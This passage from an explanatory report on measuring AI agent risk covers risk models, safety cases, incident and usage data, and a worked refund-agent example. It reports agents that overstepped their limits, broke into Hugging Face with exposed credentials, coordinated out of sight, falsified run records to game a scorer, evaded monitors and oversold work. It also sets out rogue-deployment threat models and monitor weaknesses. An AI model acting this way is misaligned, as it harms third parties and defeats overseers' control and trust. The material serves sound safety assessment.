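The workshop discussed three types of data for estimating the steps in between. Experimental data, such as benchmark results, can show that a capability exists but not how likely anyone is to use it. Historical data, such as incident reports, often leaves out what AI contributed. Expert judgement can fill the gaps, but it is slow and expensive to collect, and experts need the other two types of data to base their judgements on. If that data is poor, asking more experts may not improve the estimates.

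A harder problem is that the factors in a model depend on one another. A model with n factors has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might be related, so five factors form ten pairs and ten factors form 45. Most current models assume that the factors are independent, an assumption that Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it escape detection.

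The effect can be very large. An attack with ten steps, each of which succeeds 80% of the time, succeeds about 11% of the time if the steps are independent, but 80% of the time if attackers who can manage one step can manage them all. Murray and colleagues' cyber models avoid the largest errors of this kind by asking experts to estimate each step assuming the previous one succeeded. The models still have to account for links between the larger factors, since an attack that becomes easier may also attract more attackers.

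Insurers can check a flood model against records of past floods, but nobody can check a model of AI catastrophes this way because the events it describes haven't happened. Workshop participants found no solution to this problem, but they suggested partial checks. Modellers can vary each input to see which ones change the result, or test one part of a model with a trial in which novices attempt a task with an AI system's help. They can also build several models with different assumptions. If all of them rank the same safeguard first, that is useful even when their estimates of the total loss differ. However, models that share benchmarks and experts could also share the same mistake.

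Some parts of the cyber work could be checked sooner. Ransomware attacks on small companies are common, so if a model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and none appeared, that would be a good reason to revise the model. The comparison would be rough, because victims often don't report attacks and defences change from year to year.

### What an ordinary firm could borrow

Little of this work deals with the agents that most firms use. The workshop report covers only catastrophic misuse and some forms of loss of control. All nine cyber scenarios begin with a human attacker, so none includes an agent that deletes the wrong customer's record by mistake.

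A firm could still use the structure. For the database agent, the number of deletions would replace the number of attackers and attempts, and the error rate would replace the chance that an attack succeeds. Unlike the researchers, the firm can count most of these things. It would need expert judgement mainly for rare events, such as losing the database and its backups together, and its own engineers may know more about those than an outside AI specialist.

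### Does a number mislead more than it helps?

Several workshop participants doubted that more detailed models are worth building while the evidence is so limited. They worried that the extra detail would create "a false sense of accuracy" and make the results depend heavily on poorly supported assumptions. The cyber study partly supports this concern. Its simulations handle uncertainty carefully, but their inputs for eight of the nine scenarios are a language model's estimates of events that nobody has measured.

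Murray and colleagues reply that explicit numbers let people find exactly where they disagree. If a report says that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime, two readers can accept it while expecting very different increases, and neither can be proved wrong. The problem of the narrow ranges was discovered because the researchers had written the ranges down. The same mistake could have gone unnoticed in a verbal assessment.

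This reply is convincing for people who can examine the whole model, but less so for a manager who sees only the final figure. In the first section's example, the database agent might destroy the database and its backups once in 500 years, at a cost of €2,000,000, which is an average loss of €4,000 a year. On that figure alone, an extra backup costing €5,000 a year looks like a waste of money. But the frequency could be anywhere from once in 50 years to once in 5,000, which puts the average loss between €400 and €40,000 a year. A backup that prevented the loss for €300 a year would be worth buying across that whole range, while whether the €5,000 one is worth buying depends on what the firm can find out about the frequency.

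The charge of false precision is therefore mainly an argument against publishing single figures. Leaving out numbers wouldn't remove the uncertainty, and the firm would still have to decide about the backup. But a range helps only if its width honestly reflects the uncertainty, and the nine experts' answers suggest that people are often unsure how wide to make it.

### Safety cases

A safety case can also support a decision. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to include safety cases in their research and governance frameworks.

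A safety case for the database agent might claim that the agent can't permanently destroy customer records. Narrower claims would support this: the agent has no access to the backups, the backups run every night, and staff have shown that they can restore records from them. Each claim would need evidence, such as a list of permissions or the results of a restoration test. The safety case doesn't need an estimate of how often the agent will delete the wrong record, because its purpose is to show that such a deletion can be undone.

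This helps where a firm can block a harm outright, since showing that an agent lacks a permission is much easier than estimating how often the agent would misuse it. But people write safety cases to reach a favourable conclusion. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that assessors may define the setting too narrowly and so leave out awkward risks, and that one false claim can invalidate the whole argument. For instance, a list of the agent's own permissions would prove very little if the agent could obtain an administrator's password.

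Some researchers have tried to assign probabilities to the claims in a safety case, which raises the same problems as risk models. If an argument needs ten independent claims to be true and the assessors are 95% confident in each, they can be only about 60% confident in the conclusion. To be 90% confident in the conclusion, they would need to be about 99% confident in each claim.

Safety cases and risk models can also support each other. Murray and colleagues suggest using a risk model as evidence in a safety case, for example to back the claim that the assessors have identified and estimated all the main hazards. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) recommend guarantees against events that are unacceptable at any frequency and probability estimates for the rest. For the database agent, the firm could keep the backups completely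 out of the agent's reach and argue that the agent therefore cannot delete them. It would then need to estimate only the errors it is willing to tolerate, such as the 20 wrong deletions a year that staff can usually reverse.

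## Incidents, usage records and assessments inside companies

A risk model includes only the scenarios its developers think of, and real incidents can reveal others. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did from their own messages and records.

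### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and submit a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. ExploitGym's developers estimate that about 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. This unintentionally left many agents with a task they could not complete honestly.

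OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep each one isolated. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared software store and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent". The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its cybersecurity filters switched off for the test.

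| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| July 4–6 | Heavy agent activity causes an outage. OpenAI investigates and replaces the shared store, which erases an earlier message board |
| July 7 | OpenAI restarts its tests |
| July 8 | An agent with an impossible task sets up the main message board. Three hours after its first message, 53 agents have posted |
| July 10 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials exposed online |
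| July 11 | Hundreds of agents join the attack and gain control of some Hugging Face servers |
| July 12 | Many agents, including the main coordinators, stop at the same moment |
| July 13 | Hugging Face shuts out those that remain |

METR inferred the agents' motives from their written reasoning. The most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked in order to trick it, according to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). The agents had worked out how to generate the flags within hours, but they had concluded from the paper describing ExploitGym that the scoring software would also read the record of each run and fail any agent that had obtained its flag by another route. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, at first expected the agents to be after the answers to their tasks, according to Cotra's piece of the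 same title (2026).

OpenAI had not set up any such check. An agent could have received full marks by submitting the flag it had worked out, so the attack on another company's servers resulted from a mistaken belief about grading.

The agents also tried to alter the records of their own runs. METR found false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. All were small tests and easy to spot, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer, not people. METR found no case in which an agent erased part of its record afterwards, but it can't rule out subtler changes, because a successful one might leave no trace.

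### What a test of one agent would have missed

A robustness score would have missed most of what made this incident serious, including the effect the agents had on one another. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began. Their participation rose from about 20% to more than 90% on July 11, after one agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server. That discovery was enough to draw in hundreds of other agents. Testing an agent alone would not show this effect, because the agent would not learn of others' discoveries. The effect also differs from the shared faults described in an earlier section, which can make copies of a model fail together.

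The agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined it anyway. A test of whether they understood the rules would therefore have been falsely reassuring. METR reports that the agents tended to help their "peers". One OpenAI researcher noted that developers had trained agents to collaborate in some cases, which might explain this tendency, but METR did not investigate whether it did.

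Some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help other agents cheat. A benchmark would record such a run as an ordinary failure. One agent handed out about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine had at some point received work that could be traced back to that agent.

ExploitGym's score also depended only on the flag, so a cheating agent would have counted as a success, and the damage to Hugging Face would not have changed the score.

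Even the simplest statistic, the share of agents that took part in the attack, depends on who is counted:

| Group | Share that joined |
|---|---|
| All agents launched, if there were 30,000 | 2.3% |
| The roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board | 58% |
| The 533 agents already on the board before the attack | More than 90% |

The 30,000 figure is illustrative because OpenAI withheld the exact number. The top row is most relevant to a company that keeps its agents properly isolated, while the bottom row matters more to one that plans to let hundreds of agents share files.

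A single-agent test could still have given some warning. In the test that OpenAI built after the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its safeguards often went beyond its authorised target. Such a test can reveal this tendency, but not how far it will spread among agents that can communicate. The incident is also a good reason to test agents under unusual conditions, because impossible tasks and disabled filters are not typical of office work but led to a break-in at a real company.

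Most firms are more likely to face something like the 2025 Replit case, mentioned in the first section, in which an agent deleted a live database despite instructions not to. The case involved one agent and one customer's data, with no message board or stolen credentials. A firm could test for this kind of failure by giving an agent the same instructions and a disposable copy of the database.

### The limits of the investigation

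Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, for six days on OpenAI's premises. They interviewed nine of the company's researchers in some depth and received the agents' transcripts, including their full written reasoning. They couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but METR says it noted in the report every removal that mattered to the conclusions.

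Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, too much for three people to read, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It wrongly left a large amount of data out of one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and METR can't rule out that it misled the investigators on purpose.

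These problems affect some findings more than others. The investigators traced 100 randomly chosen messages to their authors and concluded that the available transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's relevant activity, so the finding of mass participation is fairly secure. The count of 96 falsified transcripts is much less secure, because it comes from a search by GPT-5.6 Sol that the team knows missed some cases.

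The agreed scope of METR's report left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. An assessor would need this information to estimate how likely a repeat is. The report is strong evidence that this kind of incident can happen, and it explains in detail how this one unfolded, but an assessor can't use it to calculate how often such incidents occur.

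The dates in scope also leave out part of what happened. *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026) describes three successive groups of communicating agents between May and July. The second attacked Hugging Face, and the third took over part of OpenAI's own systems. A database could list these events as one incident or three, depending on its definition of an incident.

### Why a count of incidents gives no rate

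At a US Senate hearing on agent attacks in September, METR's president argued that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed from AI systems (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). Incident databases are one way to collect such facts. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a collection that rates each incident for overreach, which is how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended, and for deceptiveness, which covers the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal evidence. The cases come from published documents such as system cards, from private reports by companies, and from cheating in METR's own tests.

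An assessor can use such a collection to find scenarios that a risk model lacks and to learn how bad they can get. But the number of cases depends on much more than how dangerous agents are:

reported incidents = E × r × d × s

E is the exposure, for example the number of tasks agents carry out; r is the incident rate per task; d is the share of incidents that someone notices; and s is the share of noticed incidents that someone reports.

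Incident counts alone cannot show which of two agents has the higher incident rate. That comparison also requires the number of tasks each agent completed and the share of its incidents that the database captured. Suppose a database lists 12 incidents for agent A and three for agent B. If A completed 60 million tasks and B only 300,000, the reported rates are one in 5 million for A and one in 100,000 for B, so B's rate is 50 times A's. If the database also captured only half of A's incidents and one in 20 of B's, the true totals are 24 and 60, and B's rate is 500 times A's.

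New reporting duties, such as those in California and New York, should raise the share of serious incidents that developers report, so a rise in the published count would partly reflect better reporting. The count also depends on how closely people look for incidents. In August, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents based on both companies' models had taken unauthorised actions online during a UK safety evaluation. Professional testers are much more likely to notice such actions than a small business whose agent is doing its accounts.

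### Rates from usage records

Usage records can supply the exposure that incident databases lack, because they include the sessions in which nothing went wrong. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used records of coding sessions to estimate how often agents misbehave. One of its categories is monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens monitoring or review without the user's permission. Another is overselling, or presenting work as better than it is. The study applied both to two sets of transcripts, one called SWE-chat and one from the research organisation Transluce:

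| Severe cases | SWE-chat | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 sessions | 0.0% of 3,671 sessions |
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 sessions | 0.1% of 3,627 sessions |

For SWE-chat, 1.9% is about 95 sessions, and chance would typically shift a figure from a sample of this size by no more than 0.4 percentage points in either direction. For Transluce, a figure that rounds to 0.0% means one case at most. Chance can't explain a gap this large, but differences in users, tasks or agents might.

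A firm with 10,000 coding sessions a year would expect about 190 severe cases of monitor evasion at the SWE-chat rate, but probably fewer than 15 at the Transluce rate. Even with good data, it would have to decide which set of users its staff resemble, so counting cases in its own records would be safer. It would also need to work out how much damage the cases do. The study's judge rated severity by the agent's behaviour, and a severe case may do no damage if a colleague catches it in review.

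For other kinds of agent, the most useful records would show which actions the agent took, which a person approved, and which were irreversible. The study of 177,000 agent tools mentioned in the first section helps identify risky kinds of action, but only a firm's own logs can show how often its agent takes them.

Approvals can change an estimate considerably. Suppose staff approve 10,000 of the database agent's 40,000 deletions a year in advance, and all 20 wrong deletions are among the 30,000 the agent makes alone. The overall error rate is one in 2,000, but the rate for deletions made without approval is one in 1,500. If the firm stopped requiring approval, it should expect about 27 wrong deletions a year, and probably more, since people tend to reserve approval for the difficult cases.

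All of this assumes the logs are accurate. On October 6, METR warned that AI systems could cover up misbehaviour, and recommended protecting the tools that record agents' actions as security-critical infrastructure. For an ordinary firm, the simplest precaution is to store the logs somewhere the agent can't write to.

### METR's assessment of four AI companies

Some evidence about agents exists only inside the companies that develop them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information on what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the models were improving. The assessment covered February 16 to March 16, 2026.

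METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

"Means" refers to the harmful actions that agents are capable of. METR assessed these capabilities with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own systems. Where progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do.

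To assess motive, METR looked at whether agents might attempt harmful actions. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken an egregious action to gain long-term power. METR relied mainly on real incidents and gave little weight to benchmarks of models' tendencies.

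Opportunity depends on whether safeguards would stop an attempt. The companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied. A METR researcher spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's monitoring from the inside, acting as a misbehaving model, and defeated it with modest effort. However, monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's planning notes. An AI agent does much of its planning in written reasoning that monitors can read, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitoring.

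METR judged that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but did not have the means to make them highly robust. The agents couldn't have hidden a large deployment from an active company investigation or kept it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

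The companies had no right to approve the final report, an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But any of them could have left the project without public notice before approving the release of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and withdrew. METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies affected how hard it resisted redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

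### How the judgement held up in July

The break-in came four months after the assessment window closed. It does not directly test METR's conclusions, because a different model was mainly responsible. Patel dates the training of the highly persistent model to May. OpenAI had also launched all the agents itself, so they were not fully a rogue deployment. The company had approved their runs, but not their communication or the attack.

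METR's account of the agents' motives held up best. In July, as in the spring, agents given hard tasks overstepped their limits to get a passing score, and METR found no sign that they sought power for its own sake. Agents were also still bad at predicting adversaries, a weakness METR had seen before, and hundreds of them spent days trying to outwit a check that did not exist.

The word "small" proved less accurate. The summary of the spring report gives no number, but few people would call 1,200 agents small. Before the investigation, Cotra, who works at METR, had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately or that one had started several others. Cotra also writes that investigators had not previously seen agents make sophisticated efforts to hide evidence of misbehaviour. The spring assessment had said that the danger would grow, but even an expert within METR had not expected anything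 like this.

The evidence on robustness is mixed. Most of the agents stopped on July 12, probably because something outside them ended their runs, though METR doesn't know what. Hugging Face shut out the others a day later. METR's account doesn't show any agents surviving a determined attempt to stop them. But after OpenAI erased the earlier message board on July 6, new agents built another within three days, and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after July 13. This contradicts METR only if OpenAI's first investigation was the kind of "active" search METR had in mind. That investigation began with an outage and led to a repair of the shared store, which suggests that OpenAI did not yet know what it was looking for.

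METR's forecast was therefore right about the direction, but it would have been equally right whether 100 or 10,000 agents had taken part, which seriously limits its use for deciding how much to spend on safeguards.

### Access before release

Developers have usually invited outside testers to examine a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that this could not have caught the July incident, which arose much earlier in development. The main model involved was not intended for release. Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every deployment. It proposes that outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Apollo has an interest in this idea because it has been moving towards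 offering the service, but the July timeline supports its argument.

METR has been pressing for similar changes. Its July guide to investigating misaligned behaviour set out what outside investigators should ask, what access they might need and how to share the findings. In October, METR published a broader proposal for telling the public more about the danger of losing control of advanced AI. Under METR's current terms, a company may redact confidential information, but METR may disclose the redaction and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

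Abdullahi (2026) reported in October, in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, that Anthropic had agreed to give METR employee-level access. Earlier arrangements were much narrower. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's own document. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it made no redactions.

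Companies have given outside assessors more access, but public disclosure has not yet increased as much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders have to trust METR's interpretation, much as they previously had to trust the company's.

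On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to grant employee-level access.

### Judgements in words and estimates in numbers

Companies also express their assessments mostly in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, reads much like a safety case. It argues, for instance, that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour broadly is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

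Readers can interpret these words very differently. One might take "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely" to mean 70%. The chance that such misalignment exists and its harm goes unmitigated is then 0.01 × 0.3, or 0.3%. Another might take them to mean 10% and 55%, which gives 0.1 × 0.45, or 4.5%, 15 times the first reader's estimate.

A verbal estimate also doesn't show how much each piece of evidence adds. Anthropic supports the "very unlikely" claim with four narrower ones, based on its experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. Suppose the odds start even and each piece of evidence cuts them by a factor of three. If the four are independent, the probability falls to 1 in 82. If they all depend on the same assumption, such as that the models don't recognise tests, it may fall only to 1 in 4.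 Anthropic lists undetected awareness of tests as a limitation of its assessment, but readers can't calculate how much it affects the estimate.

Putting a number on a risk doesn't automatically make the assessment reliable. Cotra writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the July incident feels more than 50% of the way to a full AI takeover. The figure conveys how alarmed an informed person was, but no later event could show that it should have been 30%. The cyber risk models of Murray and colleagues are far more explicit, but they too rest largely on guesses. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and sees no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. If that is right, nobody knows enough to justify a precise probability.

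Numerical estimates have worked best for common behaviour that people can count. OpenAI's researchers could measure how far off their replay forecasts for ChatGPT were and trace the largest error to its cause, which they could not have done if they had used a word like "plausibly" instead of numbers.

METR's approach has a different advantage. A rogue deployment requires means, motive and opportunity together, so the risk behaves like a product:

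P(rogue deployment) = P(means) × P(motive, given means) × P(opportunity, given both)

If assessors can show that agents lack the means, the product of means, motive and opportunity is close to zero whatever the values of the other two. METR relied on this when it claimed that agents could not make a rogue deployment highly robust, so it did not need to estimate how often agents would try. The claim was well founded for February and March because testers can measure abilities fairly directly. As agents become more capable, assessors have to rely more on motive and opportunity, for which the evidence is weaker. METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities when they tested OpenAI's internal monitoring for three weeks in the autumn, and a model that recognises a test may hide what it would otherwise do.

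## What a fuller assessment would measure

A retailer that lets an agent pay refunds needs to know how much the agent could cost it, both on a normal day and on a very bad one. Like most firms that use agents, it will never have to judge whether one could start a rogue deployment. Tests, logs, incident reports and expert judgement can each help estimate the cost.

This section uses an invented retailer and invented figures. The retailer's agent handles 10,000 refund requests a day, spread evenly around the clock. Before launch, the retailer tested the agent on 130 separate requests, and the agent got them all right. The retailer's checks miss 40% of wrong refunds, and each missed one costs $80 on average after recoveries.

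### Nine things to find out

| Quantity | For the refund agent | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | What it can pay, to whom, and which customer data it can read | System settings, and attempts at forbidden actions in a test copy |
| Exposure | 10,000 requests a day | Logs |
| Failure rate in real conditions | The share of requests it gets wrong | Tests before launch, then an audit of live refunds |
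| Severity and reversibility | $80 per missed error, and whether the bank can recall a payment | Accounts and past disputes |
| Detection and recovery | 40% of errors missed, and the hours staff need to stop a fault | Planted errors and rehearsals |
| Correlated failure | Whether one fault can make every refund wrong | A list of shared components, and the history of updates and outages |
| Interaction with other agents | Errors that pass between the refund agent and, say, a stock agent | Simulations of the whole group |
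| Change over time | Whether old results still apply after an update | Version records and repeated tests |
| Uncertainty | The range around each of the other figures | Sample sizes, and expert judgement where data is missing |

Permissions come first because they determine which harms are possible. If the agent can only return money to the card that paid for the purchase, it can't send the money to a stranger, however badly it misreads a request.

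The firm already holds much of this evidence or can collect it without the model supplier's help. Evidence about correlated failure is an exception, because the firm may not know when the supplier will change the model or which other systems depend on it.

### A normal day

After 130 clean runs, the highest failure rate that is still plausible is 2.28%, by the exact version of the rule of three. The upper limit on the expected loss is therefore:

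10,000 × 0.0228 × 0.4 × $80 ≈ $7,300 a day

At that rate the agent would make 228 wrong refunds a day, and the checks would miss 91 of them. But the true loss could be close to zero, since the agent hasn't yet made a mistake.

The $7,300 is also a limit on only one kind of loss. Jackson and colleagues point out that many risk models cover only some scenarios and so may be lower bounds on the total risk. The same is true here, since leaked customer data, for instance, would add to the losses from wrong refunds.

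### A very bad day

Now suppose a faulty update makes the agent read the wrong price column, so it pays $80 too much on every refund. Nobody notices for four hours, during which the agent handles 1,667 requests and the firm loses about $133,000.

This calculation leaves out the 40%. The firm's checks normally catch most errors, but here they compare each refund with the same wrong column, so they catch none.

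A daily cap on refunds above the normal amount would reduce the loss. The firm's payment system could halt the agent once the day's refunds run $20,000 above normal for that time of day. The fault would reach this limit after 250 refunds, or 36 minutes, and cost $20,000 instead of $133,000. A $20,000 cap on all refunds would be too low, because if correct refunds average $50, the agent pays out about $500,000 a day and would be stopped before 1 a.m. Someone should have to restart the agent by hand, because with an automatic reset at midnight, a fault that began at 10 p.m. could cost $40,000.

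The cap doesn't prevent losses on a normal day. If the agent has overpaid a few customers every day since launch, the normal amount already includes those overpayments. The cap would also miss a fault that paid the right sums to the wrong people, since the total wouldn't change.

The firm's records of past updates might show how often a fault like this will happen, which no test of the agent can do. If the firm makes 24 updates a year and one in 50 causes such a fault, it should expect a fault about every two years. The average cost would be $64,000 a year without the cap and $9,600 with it.

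### Which unknown to measure next

The firm could spend months refining every figure in the table. Varying one input at a time shows where the effort would pay off. The ranges here are again illustrative, and the error rate stays at its upper limit while the other inputs vary:

| Input | Range | Expected loss per day |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.01% to 2.28% | $32 to $7,300 |
| Share of errors missed | 20% to 60% | $3,600 to $10,900 |
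| Loss per missed error | $60 to $100 | $5,500 to $9,100 |

The error rate is the most valuable thing to measure. It also determines whether the firm should worry more about ordinary errors or faulty updates. Ordinary errors would cost about $12,000 a year at an error rate of 0.01%, much less than the $64,000 a year from faulty updates, but about $2.7 million at 2.28%. The two costs are equal when the agent gets about one request in 1,800 wrong.

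To measure the error rate, the firm could pick 1,300 live refunds at random and have staff work out the correct result for each. At five minutes a refund, this would take about 108 hours. If all 1,300 were right, the upper limit on the expected loss would fall to about $740 a day. If 13 were wrong, the best estimate of the error rate would be 1%, or $3,200 a day. The firm could then study those 13 mistakes to learn how many the usual checks had missed and how much the mistakes cost, although so few cases would give only rough figures.

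### From simulation to live use

Auditing live refunds requires the agent to pay real money, which is risky while its error rate is so uncertain. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, suggests increasing the exposure gradually in four stages. The refund agent would start with simplified, made-up requests, then work in a realistic copy of the refund system that can't pay anyone. It would next handle a few hundred real requests a day in a closely supervised pilot, and then move to full deployment with monitoring. If the results of one stage don't match those of the stage before, the team should find out why before continuing.

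Close supervision makes a pilot safe, but Reid and colleagues warn that it may hide problems that appear only when people step back. In the refund pilot, staff who review every payment will catch nearly all the errors. The pilot can therefore measure the agent's error rate, but not the share of errors that the usual checks miss. To measure that share, the firm would have to plant known errors among ordinary refunds and count how many get through.

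To allow for the difference between simulation and real use, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor, which should be larger when the simulation is less reliable. This doesn't work for an agent that has never failed a test, because any multiple of zero is zero. The firm could instead apply the factor to the upper limit. A factor of three would raise the limit on the expected loss from $7,300 to about $22,000 a day, but three would be a guess. A pilot can provide evidence for choosing the factor. If the agent fails 0.2% of the time in simulation and 0.6% in the pilot, three is about right for that agent and that simulation.

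Staff can also rehearse their response to a fault before launch. In one of the Gradient Institute's examples, testers plant one wrong figure and time how long a manager takes to trace the resulting problems back to it. An afternoon's rehearsal would be worthwhile if it showed staff how to stop the agent an hour sooner, because each hour of the four-hour fault costs the retailer about $33,000.

### When several agents work together

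The retailer probably won't stop at one agent. It might add others to manage stock, set prices and look for fraud, and testing each one separately would not show how they behave as a group. Reid and colleagues describe six ways in which a group of agents can fail even though one organisation controls them all. Adapted to the retailer, they might look like this:

- **Cascading errors.** The refund agent misreads 10.5 as 105 returned items, and the stock agent cancels an order on the strength of it.
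- **Misunderstood messages.** The fraud agent reports a customer as "cleared", meaning that the identity check is complete, and the refund agent pays the claim.
- **Shared blind spots.** All the agents run on the same model and miss the same new kind of fraud.
- **Conformity.** One agent confidently gives a wrong answer, and the others agree with it.
- **Poor models of each other.** The price agent cuts a price without telling the refund agent, which goes on refunding the old one.
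- **Conflicting targets.** The refund agent's target is fast payment and the fraud agent's is low losses, so each works against the other.

Shared blind spots and conformity can look the same, because in both cases all the agents agree on something false. The firm can tell the two apart by asking each agent for its answer before showing it the others' answers. If the agents are all wrong from the start, the firm needs a different model for at least one of them. If some switch from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the others' answers, keeping the answers separate may be enough.

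Agents with conflicting targets can get around a spending limit without any attack or malfunction. In a hypothetical example from the Gradient Institute, one agent has to keep products in stock and another has to limit the cash tied up in inventory. The second agent starts requiring the finance chief's approval for orders above $10,000. The first responds by splitting its large orders into several of $9,999. Both agents meet their targets, but the company loses its bulk discounts and sometimes runs out of stock anyway. Testing either agent alone would reveal nothing wrong. Reid and colleagues recommend simulating several months of purchases and recording the company's profit alongside each agent's own target.

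For cascading errors, they suggest planting one error in a simulation and measuring the total loss once it has passed through every agent. If an $80 mistake by the refund agent led the stock agent to lose another $400, the loss per missed error would be $480 instead of $80, and the upper limit on a normal day's loss would also be six times as high.

The Gradient Institute's report uses hypothetical examples and gives no rates for the six failures. It also assumes that an organisation controls how its agents are set up. After the Hugging Face break-in, organisations shouldn't take that control for granted. They should test whether agents meant to work separately can reach one another, for instance through shared storage.

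### Helpers, learning and missing scenarios

Some agents start other agents, called sub-agents, to do part of their work. If the refund agent divided its requests among five sub-agents, each with its own $20,000 cap, all five would reach their caps during the four-hour fault. The firm would lose $100,000, which is not much less than it would lose with no cap. The cap has to apply to the group's total, and the firm needs to know how many sub-agents exist and what each is allowed to do. Methods for managing the risks of such groups are much less mature than those for single agents.

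An agent also needs new tests after any change, which is manageable when the firm controls the timing of changes. This is harder with a self-improving agent, which might, for example, save lessons from past refunds and apply them to new ones. After a month, it is no longer the same agent that passed the 130 tests. The firm could run a set of tests every week, but it would need to include new requests each time because the agent might have saved the answers to the old ones. For a job as routine as refunds, switching the learning off between reviews may be simpler.

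Guidance on agents deals mainly with controlling known risks, and there is no established way to find scenarios that nobody has listed. A firm can at least estimate how complete its list of scenarios is by checking each incident against it. If four of the first ten incidents were of a kind that the assessment had left out, the firm should expect more surprises and keep tight limits on its agents.

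### What an insurer would need to know

The retailer might prefer to pay an insurer to take on some of the risk, but the insurer would have to set a price. Ordinary errors by the refund agent could cost $12,000 a year or $2.7 million, and 130 tests without an error can't show which is closer. Few firms would buy the policy if the insurer based its premium on the higher figure, but the insurer could lose a great deal of money if it used the lower one. Car insurers can look at many years of claims, but agents have no comparable record, and methods for pricing their failures are still at an early stage.

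Responsibility is also unsettled. A wrong refund might be the fault of the retailer, the company that built the agent or the supplier of the model, and the insurer needs to know whose policy should cover the loss.

Correlated failure is a particular problem for insurers, whose business depends on customers not all making claims at once. Suppose one insurer covers 100 retailers like this one, and a faulty update to a shared model causes the four-hour fault at all of them. The claims would total $13.3 million, or $2 million with a $20,000 cap at each retailer. An insurer could reasonably insist on such a cap, which is far easier to verify than an error rate.

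### Harms without a price

Some harms don't fit into this kind of calculation. The refund agent can read customers' addresses, so someone posing as a customer might get it to reveal where a former partner now lives. A customer returning a faulty heater might ask the agent whether it is safe to use until the replacement arrives, and a wrong answer could cause a fire. The firm could estimate the damages it would have to pay, but that would measure its own loss rather than the victim's.

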